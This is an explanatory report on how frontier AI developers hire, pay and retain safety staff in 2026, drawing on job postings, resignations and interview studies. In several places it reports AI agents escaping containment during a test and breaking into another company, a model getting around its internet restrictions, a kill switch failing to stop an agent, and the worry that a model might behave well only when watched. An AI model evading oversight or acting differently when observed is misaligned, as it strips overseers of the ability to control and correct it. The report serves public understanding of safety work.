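Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more worried about honest mistakes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check, such as deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe. Agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, and the company would then trust a model it shouldn't. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to this kind of research.

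If that is right, demand will shift towards people who can design new tests and judge arguments that no test can settle. Human review isn't enough if the reviewer is rushed or too ready to approve the work. When Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training exercises in 2026, human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, and the exercises stayed in use.

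## Who is hired, by what routes and at what pay?

Frontier developers recruit safety staff from machine-learning research, computer security, weapons control, intelligence work and the trust-and-safety departments of internet platforms. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic advertised various safety jobs at salaries between $230,000 and $445,000 a year, not counting any shares. Plenty of junior researchers want the work, but experienced researchers and security specialists are harder to find.

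### What employers ask for

Eight job postings that were online between March and August 2026 give some idea of the requirements. Seven are Anthropic's and one is OpenAI's, so they are a poor guide to hiring at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. They also lean towards trust-and-safety roles.

Several of the jobs need two kinds of experience that rarely go together. Anthropic wants its cyber enforcement analyst to know how attackers break into systems or write malware, and also to have reviewed content or investigated abuse in large volumes, which a professional security tester may never have done. The analyst must also be able to search data using SQL or Python.

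Anthropic asks for a more conventional platform career for its child-safety analyst. Candidates must have worked directly on child-safety enforcement, managed content reviewers and expanded a review operation. Python is optional. Anthropic prefers people who know the classification standards for abuse material and have reported cases to bodies such as NCMEC.

The job closest to law and government is Anthropic's *Senior Safeguards Policy Lead, Cyber Harms* (2026), based in Washington. The person hired sets the rules on who may use the company's most sensitive cyber capabilities and deals with regulators. They don't need to write code, but they do need to know about coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker before telling the public. Anthropic prefers candidates who have a secret-level security clearance or could get one.

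Some trust-and-safety staff test models before launch, which OpenAI treats as preparedness work. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations*, for example, runs evaluations on a new model and looks for places where it behaves worse than the last one. Anthropic asks for a bachelor's degree in a relevant field or equivalent experience, so this may be one of the easier jobs to enter without a research career.

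The table also includes a ban-evasion job listed on the job board hotfix.jobs and two weapons jobs.

| Job | Employer and date | Experience the employer wants | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Researcher, biological and chemical risks** | OpenAI, July 2026, from Axios | Specialist knowledge of biological and chemical risks | $295,000–$445,000 |
| **Policy manager, chemical weapons and explosives** | Anthropic, March 2026 | PhD in chemistry or a related field; at least five to eight years in chemical weapons or explosives defence | $245,000–$285,000 |
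| **Policy manager, conventional weapons** | Anthropic, August 2026 | Work at a defence laboratory, research agency or weapons maker; knowledge of weapons law | $245,000–$285,000 |
| **Senior policy lead, cyber** | Anthropic, August 2026 | Dealing with the US government on cybersecurity; vulnerability disclosure | $285,000–$330,000 |
| **Enforcement analyst, cyber** | Anthropic, July 2026 | Knowledge of attack techniques; content review or abuse investigation; SQL or Python | $285,000–$330,000 |
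| **Enforcement analyst, child safety** | Anthropic, July 2026 | Child-safety enforcement; managing content review; data analysis | $245,000–$285,000 |
| **Enforcement analyst, ban evasion** | Anthropic, July 2026, from hotfix.jobs | At least five years' experience; SQL and fraud detection | $245,000–$285,000 |
| **Enforcement analyst, safety evaluations** | Anthropic, March 2026 | Bachelor's degree or equivalent; data analysis | $230,000–$270,000 |

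### Weapons specialists

According to its careers site, Anthropic has been recruiting a *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*. The listing was online in March 2026, and Anthropic was advertising the job again on 28 April. The manager works out how someone might obtain ingredients, make a weapon and use it, then designs tests of whether a model could help. They also review users' conversations, respond to dangerous requests and help engineers improve detection systems. OpenAI would probably divide these tasks between its preparedness staff and its investigators.

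Candidates should also understand how a "dirty bomb" uses explosives to spread radioactive material. Anthropic would welcome people from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency, defence contractors or government laboratories. Many of them have spent their careers trying to stop states and terrorist groups from making weapons, so they know the subject even if language models are new to them.

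The PhD and the years of experience in the posting describe an ideal candidate, and the person Anthropic hires may have neither. The minimum education is a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification.

Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) covers weapons ranging from firearms to autonomous systems that choose and attack targets without human approval. Much of the technology also has civilian uses. Code that keeps a delivery drone on course, for example, could help guide a weapon. Anthropic therefore wants someone who has worked on weapons systems and can write rules that engineers and enforcement analysts can apply. Hands-on experience with arms export controls is an advantage.

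Anthropic has also advertised for enforcement analysts who work under such rules. One posting, *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026), covers chemical and explosives harms, and another, listed on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, covers radiological and nuclear harms. By September the company was looking for a manager to lead threat intelligence on all these weapons, according to Effective Altruism. For the job in *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Violence & Extremism*, Anthropic accepts a background in threat intelligence, policy enforcement or counterterrorism.

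### What hires had done before

The known careers of people hired for safety jobs are a useful check on the postings, although most of these people are senior. OpenAI's first three heads of Preparedness were an MIT machine-learning professor, a long-serving technology manager and a former product manager who had worked at two rival developers. None was primarily a biologist or a weapons expert. OpenAI seems to have wanted a head who understood models and could run projects, with subject specialists under them.

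Trust-and-safety leaders more often come from other technology companies. Jacob Klein came to Anthropic from Coinbase, and Ben Nimmo led threat intelligence at Meta before he joined OpenAI in 2024 to investigate influence operations. Nimmo's experience is relevant at OpenAI because networks of fake accounts behave similarly whether they are posting on Facebook or using a chatbot to write the posts.

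Red-teamers' backgrounds are harder to summarise because many are outside experts who work on a single launch and may never appear on the company's staff list. Permanent staff also do some of this work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its systems before releasing a model.

### Routes into the jobs

A common route into safety research is a fellowship, in which a newcomer works on a project for several months with an experienced mentor. MATS is one of the best-known programmes, and Anthropic runs its own. A May 2026 review of the evidence on AI safety hiring estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships in 2026. A year earlier, McAleese had counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the whole field. Both figures are rough, but one year's fellows could outnumber the existing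 workforce by about two to one, and the field would have to grow very fast to employ them all.

Fellowships are also hard to get into. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and reviewers with thousands of applications can't spend long on each. Even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so these programmes probably reject many people who would have been good at the work. Some programmes still take fewer fellows than they have room for.

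MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. Other programmes may do worse, particularly short or remote ones, because MATS can choose from unusually strong applicants. The 80% also includes people at universities, charities and government bodies, so the share who joined frontier developers is smaller.

Platform staff and government specialists can skip this route. Someone who has run a child-safety review team at a social network already has the experience Anthropic asks for and mainly needs to learn how people misuse chatbots. Government experience helps with jobs that involve regulators or classified information. Axios reported in July 2026 that skilled people were choosing private companies over government, which may leave the government with fewer people able to check the companies' work.

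Applicants may also have to show that they care about the company's aims. On the application form for the chemical-weapons job, Anthropic asks why they want to work there, and says that it values the answer highly and that good answers are typically 200 to 400 words long. This could help the company avoid people who would treat safety as a formality, but it could also favour applicants who already know how people in AI safety talk.

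Experienced staff often move between developers. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, and Jan Leike went the other way in 2024. Rogelberg notes that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other researchers left OpenAI in 2020, partly because they thought it was putting commercial success ahead of safety, and founded Anthropic the following year. A hire from a competitor brings useful knowledge of how that company tests its models but leaves a vacancy there.

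### Which skills are scarce?

The May 2026 review found the clearest shortage among senior researchers who can lead a project and supervise others. John Teichman of MATS, who interviewed hiring managers, found that this shortage also hurts junior applicants. A team with nobody free to mentor newcomers will only hire people who can already work independently, so newcomers can't get the experience they need to become independent. AI agents may make this worse by doing more of the tasks that junior researchers used to learn on.

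Research managers are especially hard to find. They don't need to be outstanding researchers, so someone with a good technical background who is better at organising other people's work than at doing research could be more valuable as a manager. But fellowships mostly train people to do research rather than manage a team.

Computer security is another gap. The review cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board, which advertises work on AI risk and other causes. In that analysis, nearly half of the AI companies' positions required information-security skills. Very few training programmes prepare people for AI security. Demand has probably increased since then, because companies created more jobs in containing and monitoring models after the break-ins of summer 2026.

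For policy work, employers want people who understand both the technology and the government. Even fewer candidates qualify because jobs dealing with US regulators usually have to be in Washington, and some government jobs require citizenship or a security clearance. General administrative and organising jobs in the field can attract hundreds of applicants, but employers complain that almost none have the right experience.

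The evidence for all of this is weak. Much of it is anecdotes, unpublished data and surveys from as long ago as 2023. The review relies heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS, which trains researchers, and the funder Coefficient Giving. Its author acknowledged that she had been in the field for only four months, and she had asked more experienced people to check her work. Many of the sources don't define "research".

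It is also a review of the AI safety field, much of which consists of charities, so it covers little of the trust and safety work inside companies. Enforcement analysts may be easier to find, since platforms have employed large numbers of moderators and investigators for years and Meta has been cutting risk-review jobs. But few of them will have the specialist knowledge of weapons or hacking that Anthropic now asks for.

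### Is the pool too narrow?

David Robinson, OpenAI's former safety transparency lead, thinks AI companies are ignoring people who already know how to prevent disasters. He wrote that none of the colleagues he had met at OpenAI had professional experience in aviation safety or nuclear operations, though this doesn't rule out that others did. Robinson worked there for three and a half years, oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

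Robinson argues that nuclear engineers and aviation experts have learned from fatal accidents how to design systems in which no single failure causes a disaster. As an example of what happens without that discipline, he cites a "kill switch" that failed to stop an AI agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. A nuclear plant engineer would expect to test an emergency stop regularly and to have a second way to shut the system down if the first failed.

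Anthropic recruits well beyond computer science for its weapons jobs. It was seeking a nuclear specialist as early as July 2025, in *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, for a team that deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The conventional-weapons posting lists aerospace engineering and guidance systems among its preferred backgrounds. But the people in these jobs study how a user might build a weapon. Robinson wants people who know how to run a dangerous operation without accidents, and a specialist in nuclear smuggling, for example, may never have worked in a reactor control room.

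A few people have brought experience in high-reliability engineering to AI safety work outside the developers. One engineer who spent fifteen years in the space industry now writes risk-management standards for AI. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is by a researcher who worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm whose staff built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles. The researcher worked on early designs there, not on the missile systems, and says they are not a real expert. Neither is an example of a frontier developer hiring a safety engineer.

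OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that it was continuing to tighten its security procedures and was willing to pause training or delay a launch when necessary, according to the Israeli news site ynet. That fairly describes what the company did in the summer and autumn of 2026, but the response did not address recruitment, and a company that pauses often can still lack people who know how to prevent the next failure.

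A better defence is that the older industries' methods depend on knowing what a system should do. An aircraft engineer can calculate the load a wing must bear, then test the wing well beyond that load. Language models have no such specification, so an aviation expert could give only limited help in judging whether a model is deceptive.

This defence is much less convincing for the computer systems around the model. Nuclear safety engineers routinely spot when a single barrier stands between a hazard and the public, as with the unmonitored model that escaped in July 2026. They don't need a theory of how the model thinks to do this. Robinson's objection is therefore strongest for staff who contain models and respond to incidents, and weaker for those who study models' behaviour.

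The usual routes of entry also make the problem harder to fix. An experienced air-accident investigator is unlikely to compete with recent graduates for a research fellowship. Employers face a trade-off between experienced outsiders who may not share the field's concerns and committed juniors who have never run anything large. A developer that wanted safety engineers would probably have to approach them directly and give them enough authority to change how other departments work.

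### What the jobs pay

The highest advertised pay in the sample is for OpenAI's biological and chemical risk researcher, whose base salary could reach $445,000. Anthropic's enforcement and policy jobs pay between $230,000 and $330,000. OpenAI's head of Preparedness could earn about a quarter more than the researcher's maximum. Rogelberg gives the salary as $555,000 plus equity (shares or rights to shares), while *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* (Tang, 2026) describes that figure as the top of the base-pay range.

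Pay at Anthropic varies with the subject. The pay range for its cyber analyst is about 16% higher than for its child-safety analyst, although the two jobs have similar duties. The chemical-weapons manager, who ideally has a PhD and at least five years in the field, has the same pay range as the ban-evasion analyst. The most likely explanation is that banks, technology companies and security firms compete for people who understand hacking, while experts in chemical weapons have few potential private employers.

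Pay for cyber roles also appears to be rising. Anthropic's *Analyst, Safeguards (Cyber Harms)* listing offered $220,000 to $255,000 until it came down in August 2025. The July 2026 range of $285,000 to $330,000 is about 29% higher. Some of the difference may reflect a more senior job, but models also got better at hacking over that year, which gave Anthropic a good reason to pay more.

Top capability researchers, who make models more powerful, can earn far more than safety staff. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer said Altman was exaggerating how common such offers were. Yet Tang called a $555,000 safety salary "eye-watering", which shows how different pay expectations are for the two kinds of work. The pay gap is probably much smaller for ordinary researchers. OpenAI's salary range for the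 biological-risk job suggests it recruits those specialists in the same market as its other technical staff, and any large difference is more likely to be in the shares they receive.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR have no shares to offer, and evaluators embedded at Anthropic can't hold its shares either. A non-profit could match an AI company's salaries and still pay much less overall if the company's value was rising quickly.

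Governments find it hard to match even the salary. The main pay scale for US civil servants stops just below $200,000, although agencies have some ways to pay specialists more. The salary for Anthropic's nuclear-harms analyst starts at $245,000. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000, and the top of that range is also worth less than $200,000. People may still choose to check developers' work for a government because they value the independence or the public service, but they give up a lot of money to do it.

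Hourly pay varies enormously. Human researchers in Anthropic's study of AI agents received $150 an hour, which would come to about $312,000 over a full working year, but the work lasted a day at most. Sama's labellers in Kenya took home $1.32 to $2 an hour.

The lowest salary for Anthropic's child-safety analyst is roughly $118 an hour over a 40-hour week, about 60 times the top of Sama's pay range. This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the Sama figure is after tax, dates from several years earlier and comes from a country with much lower living costs. The analyst also has more responsibility.

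### What advertised pay leaves out

Shares are the largest omission from the advertised pay, so two jobs with the same salary can pay very different amounts. Anthropic mentions in its postings that it may match employees' donations of equity to charity, but it doesn't state how many shares an employee receives. Suppose an analyst with a salary of $285,000 also gets shares worth $400,000, vesting in equal parts over four years. The shares add $100,000 a year if their value stays the same and $200,000 a year if it doubles as soon as the analyst joins. They may also be hard to sell while the company is private.

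A posted salary range doesn't show what the company usually offers. Most hires might start near the bottom, with the top reserved for a few people the company badly wants. Postings rarely include the likely bonus or how quickly pay rises. A salary that looks very high in most places also buys much less in San Francisco.

Working conditions can matter as much as pay. Anthropic advertises the same salary for its child-safety analyst and ban-evasion analyst jobs, although the child-safety job is probably much more distressing.

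## Why do safety staff leave, and what makes others stay?

Many of the safety staff who publicly explain why they quit say their company is taking too many risks with AI. Others object to a particular policy, such as advertising in ChatGPT, and a few give no clear reason. AI companies don't publish the figures that would show whether safety staff leave more often than their colleagues. Safety staff who stay often have similar worries but believe they can do more good inside the company, and leaving could also cost them shares worth a lot of money.

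### Six public departures

The table lists six well-known resignations from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jacob Coxon's job was to make models more capable, but press reports often group him with safety staff because of what he said when he left.

| Person and date | Job | Stated reason | Company's response | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jan Leike**, May 2024 | Head of alignment, OpenAI | Products had taken priority over safety | Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do | Anthropic |
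| **Miles Brundage**, October 2024 | Head of AGI Readiness, OpenAI | Wanted independence and more freedom to publish | OpenAI said it supported his decision | Founded a non-profit that promotes AI audits |
| **Mrinank Sharma**, February 2026 | Head of the Safeguards Research Team, Anthropic | Nothing specific | Anthropic said he was not its head of safety | Planned to study poetry |
| **Zoë Hitzig**, February 2026 | Research scientist, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | OpenAI's general position is that it will label ads and they won't influence answers | Unknown |
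| **Jacob Coxon**, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards superintelligence | No official response known; a senior colleague agreed with him | Unknown |
| **David Robinson**, October 2026 | Led the writing of launch safety reports, OpenAI | The company's culture was too careless | OpenAI said it pauses training or holds back models when necessary | Unknown |

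Leike and Robinson both resigned from safety jobs over safety concerns. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported that Leike blamed a decline over several years. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, according to a Fortune (2025) article about the departure of Steven Adler, a safety researcher who called the race to build AGI a very risky gamble.

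Coxon also cited safety, but he worked on pretraining, the first stage of training. He spent three years on this at OpenAI and then Anthropic, which he joined partly for its reputation for caution, according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and "gambling with our lives".

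Coxon worried that competition in the industry would eventually make Anthropic compromise on safety. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He told Axios that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic do this to stay ahead of its rivals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

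Tech Brew (2026) reports that Hitzig announced her resignation in a New York Times article about ads in ChatGPT. She argued that users had given the chatbot an unprecedented "archive of human candor", and she expected OpenAI's promises about advertising to weaken as it came to depend on the income. Her concerns, privacy and manipulation, are closer to trust-and-safety work than to preparedness.

Brundage wanted to work on problems affecting the whole industry, with fewer limits on what he could publish. Two months before Brundage left, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April 2024, described similar limits in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He said there was a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered appropriate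 to publish.

Sharma's reasons are the hardest to identify. In his letter, he mentions "pressures to set aside what matters most" and how hard it is to "truly let our values govern our actions", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. He was also worried about crises unrelated to AI. His resignation is therefore weak evidence of any particular failing at Anthropic.

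The reasons people give for leaving may also be incomplete. Someone who honestly objects to a company's safety record may be tired or have a better offer too. Robinson hired a public relations firm but maintained that speaking out was his own decision, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. Preparing for publicity doesn't make his argument wrong, and he gave enough detail for readers to judge it.

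### Robinson's argument against trial and error

Robinson had worked in OpenAI's safety systems department since October 2024, on the Trustworthy AI team, which documented the company's models, according to Infobae's *Líder de seguridad de OpenAI renuncia y critica la cultura* (2026). On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published his reasons for leaving under the headline "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

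He says his colleagues at OpenAI saw early that larger AI systems would be more intelligent, and were right to bet on it. But he thinks this success left them extremely confident and in the habit of working in "perpetual sprints", a phrase quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. As a result, he says, their approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", as quoted in Mint.

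OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson objects that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). A mistake in an early chatbot might have produced an offensive answer, whereas the mistake in July 2026 led to a break-in at another company.

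Robinson's other main example is the model that got around its internet restrictions in September. OpenAI's monitoring should have shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. He concludes that a place where such things can happen should not be building minds that might be more intelligent than people.

He also writes that "the time for trial and error is over", arguing that the companies may not be able to keep learning from mistakes. Models are improving faster than researchers' understanding of alignment, and current tests can't guarantee that a model will behave well after release. If a much more capable model behaved well only while people were watching, the first failure might be too serious to correct.

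Robinson wants AI companies to plan more slowly and to use the safety expertise of industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Before they build significantly more capable systems, he also wants new science that can show whether models will make safe choices when no one is observing them. He doesn't think particular rules or laws would be enough, because he sees the problem as cultural. But he expects that stronger incentives for safety will have to come from outside the companies.

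OpenAI replied that it keeps its models' capabilities within what it can control and protect, and slows down when necessary by pausing training or withholding a model (Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). Spokesperson Drew Pusateri added that the company was strengthening security where it develops and tests models, working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring.

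Some of OpenAI's recent behaviour supports this reply. Five days before the essay appeared, the company cancelled the release of GPT‑6.1 Astra because its own tests had found problems, which is what Robinson wants a careful company to do. But the training pauses in August and September better fit his description of a company learning by trial and error, since each followed an escape. Pusateri's list of improvements fits it too, because the company fixed its monitoring after a failure.

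The July attack doesn't quite fit Robinson's argument, because the agents escaped during a test. Slower product releases would not have prevented it, although better containment might have.

His argument is also stronger for some jobs than others. A trust-and-safety team can learn a lot from the first hundred people who use a new feature for scams, and it couldn't have predicted all their methods in advance. A company can recover from those mistakes but might not recover from releasing a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

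### Do safety staff leave more often than their colleagues?

Kokotajlo gave the best-known estimate of turnover in August 2024. He said that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that nearly half had left within months, leaving about 16. Goldman names eight people who left after Leike and Ilya Sutskever did, which supports part of the estimate. Kokotajlo thought people were "sort of individually giving up" rather than coordinating their departures.

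An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record on safety and welcomed rigorous debate about risk, but did not give a different number. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company and had left four months earlier, so he may have relied partly on friends who still worked there. He also decided who counted as an AGI safety researcher, and his estimate doesn't include staff who dealt with the risks of existing products.

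In one of the few company-wide comparisons, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire drew on its database of people's careers and didn't separate safety staff from other employees.

At the rate SignalFire estimated for OpenAI as a whole, about four of the company's 30 AGI safety staff would have left in eight months. Kokotajlo reported that 14 did, which suggests that they left unusually quickly in 2024. But SignalFire's figure is for new hires over a different period, and 2024 was exceptional because the group lost both its leaders and OpenAI dissolved their team. The comparison is weak evidence about safety staff in other years or at other companies, and no evidence about trust-and-safety staff.

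Public resignations don't show whether safety staff leave at a higher rate than other employees. Suppose a company has 200 safety staff and 4,000 other employees, and a fifth of each group leaves every year, which is 40 safety staff and 800 others. If five of the 40 publish a letter about the dangers of AI and none of the 800 does, newspapers will report a wave of safety resignations even though both groups are leaving at the same rate.

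The error could also go the other way, since most people leave quietly. Some may do so because they fear a legal dispute or want to work for the company again. Calculating a departure rate would also require the number of people who could have left, which frontier developers don't publish. Some of the most widely reported leavers, such as Coxon, wouldn't count toward that rate.

People can leave a safety job without leaving the company. OpenAI's first two heads of Preparedness moved to other work inside OpenAI, so a company-wide retention figure would count them as having stayed. Safety researchers can also continue their work at a competitor. Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and went on doing alignment research at Anthropic.

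Long service is also hard to interpret. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. People may leave quickly, but OpenAI had also grown so fast that most of its staff would be recent hires even if few had left.

### Strains particular to the job

The most useful research on why the work is difficult predates most of these departures. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former "ethics workers" whose job was to make technology companies' AI products fairer or less harmful. Some belonged to trust-and-safety teams. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without an ethics role and were included to show how colleagues saw the ethics work.

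Most of the people interviewed found their colleagues friendly and willing to help in principle. Problems arose when a recommendation would take time to carry out. Product managers controlled staff and schedules, and they often consulted the ethics team only after training a model, when changes were expensive. One former engineer, called Morgan in the study, said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch.

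Staff also struggled because nobody could see the harm they had prevented. James was an intern at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to show that leaving a feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, and he never saw strong enough evidence. Safety staff at a frontier developer face the same problem. A vaccine researcher will complain if a classifier wrongly blocks them, but the company may never find out that the classifier stopped someone from making a weapon.

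Preventing a launch can also cost colleagues money. Ali and colleagues found that companies judged employees by product measures such as revenue and number of users, so a delay could hurt someone's chance of promotion. Many employees at frontier developers also own shares. If a cancelled release reduced the company's value by 3%, an engineer with $1 million in shares would lose $30,000 on paper. Safety staff with shares would lose money too, which makes it harder for them to recommend a delay.

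The people interviewed often felt responsible for decisions they had no power to make. Dave, who had started his previous company's AI ethics work, realised that if a serious problem arose around a launch, he would be the one to see it and might have to blow the whistle without protection. He left partly because of that stress. He also said that people in his role had to tell teams to abandon a product, though they were often too junior to make that decision. Preparedness staff at OpenAI are in a similar position when they write the evidence for a launch that someone else will approve.

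Ethics workers had no formal power, so they depended on persuasion. Kate, who had worked at several companies, rarely used the word "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. Dave tried to find out who had the most influence on a team before presenting his results.

Reorganisations were particularly damaging because they could separate staff from the people they had spent months getting to know. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out which projects earlier staff had already tried. OpenAI's safety staff have also had frequent changes of manager.

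People from marginalised backgrounds often felt a stronger duty to object, partly because they had experienced discrimination themselves, and they were more likely to face hostility when they objected. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 became international news.

Two other studies found similar problems. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and found that companies often acted only under outside pressure. Metcalf, Moss and boyd argued in 2019 that ethics staff had to work against several beliefs common in Silicon Valley, including that technology can solve almost any problem. Seven years later, Robinson made a very similar complaint about "unimpeded optimism".

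These studies apply only partly to frontier developers. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the 25 who agreed may not be typical. They mostly worked on fairness at companies with between 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Safety is more central at a company like Anthropic, whose leaders talk about catastrophic risk in public. Ali and colleagues also approached ten product managers at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company, which would be surprising at OpenAI or Anthropic.

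Safety frameworks may also make the work easier. Engineers sometimes asked the ethics workers whether a fairness score of 80% or 85% would be good enough, and there was often no clear answer. Preparedness staff can refer to a framework, although they may still have to argue about whether a model has reached a threshold written in words. But a framework doesn't fix deadlines, reorganisations or the lack of a veto, which were the main complaints in the interviews.

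### What keeps people there

Some people stay because they believe leaving the technology to others would be worse. In his resignation thread, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well. But Anthropic's staff expected nobody else to act responsibly, so they thought they should try to build the technology first, according to *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Coxon thought accepting a race for this reason required extraordinary confidence that no better path existed.

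Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon, who had quit, but stayed at the company. He said Anthropic had no plan yet, presumably for keeping superintelligence under control (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). An alignment researcher could reasonably see the lack of a plan as a reason to stay and work on one.

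Colleagues are another reason to stay. Robinson criticised OpenAI's culture but described the people he had worked with as intelligent, hard-working and trying to make good choices, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Staff may also feel that leaving would give their friends more work and less support.

But Kokotajlo warned that close colleagues can narrow each other's views. He said that what people at a company considered reasonable depended on what most of them thought and on their incentives, so he wasn't surprised that each company concluded its own victory would be good for humanity.

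Researchers inside AI companies also have access to unreleased models, training data and the computing power to run large experiments. Someone studying whether a model hides its intentions may find that work very hard to do elsewhere. Since October 2026, METR's evaluators at Anthropic have had similar access without being employees, which makes access a weaker reason to stay than it used to be, though there are still very few such positions.

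Shares can make leaving expensive, especially for new employees. Anthropic's shares don't begin to vest until an employee has worked there for six months, and Coxon left after four, before any of his shares vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he had nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value when he criticised the company, which makes his warning more credible.

Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $800,000 that vest evenly over four years, with nothing in the first six months. The researcher would lose all of them by leaving after four months, and half by leaving after two years. If the shares had tripled in value by then, that half would be worth $1.2 million. Leaving therefore costs more when the company is growing fast, which may also be when it is taking the risks that worry its safety staff.

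Vesting affects both whether and when people leave. The Free Press Journal reports that researchers who quit other companies over safety had typically worked there for years and already owned their shares. Some may have waited for their shares to vest, while others may have taken that long to lose faith in the company.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

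The case for staying is strongest for people who can still change decisions. Hirschman pointed out that those who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which deprives it of the people most likely to complain. If the most worried preparedness researchers all quit before a launch, the remaining staff may be more willing to accept a weak test. By contrast, when a capability researcher such as Coxon leaves, his departure slows the work he objects to, if only slightly.

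In a late-2026 podcast for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin urges staff to object "loudly and clearly" from inside. He argues that many people at AI companies want to do the right thing, and that managers fear losing current and future employees who decide the company is behaving badly. Events may also move too fast for governments to respond, since a new law might take years, while a researcher who objects in a meeting can influence a decision the same day.

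Wiblin's example is a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The draft would let the federal government halt the training of a dangerous model only if the commerce secretary persuaded a court in Washington that the risk was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. It would also override many state laws on AI. Wiblin asked Anthropic's staff to tell the company the proposal was bad, and thought its policy team would probably listen if staff kept up the pressure.

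Voice suits this sort of problem because staff can ask for a specific change. But they can do little about plans they haven't heard of, as this example also shows. Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of the draft after it leaked and drew heavy criticism online, so it is unclear how much any objections from staff contributed.

Managers also have more reason to listen to objections from staff who might leave. Wiblin accepts this and says staff should sometimes quit and speak publicly. Staff whose unvested shares make them very unlikely to leave have less bargaining power. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 may have made others more cautious about objecting.

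Companies can also get used to a critic. Hirschman, writing about officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War, described how a government could give dissenters a recognised role and then discount their objections because they were predictable. Colleagues of a safety researcher who objects to every launch could similarly come to treat the objection as a routine step before going ahead.

People who leave can say more, to a much larger audience. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views. Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down four days after the post appeared, but he could already have been writing his essay, so the timing doesn't show that Coxon persuaded him. Coxon acknowledged that one resignation would not slow the race, and he urged researchers still at AI companies to use the moment to demand different conditions.

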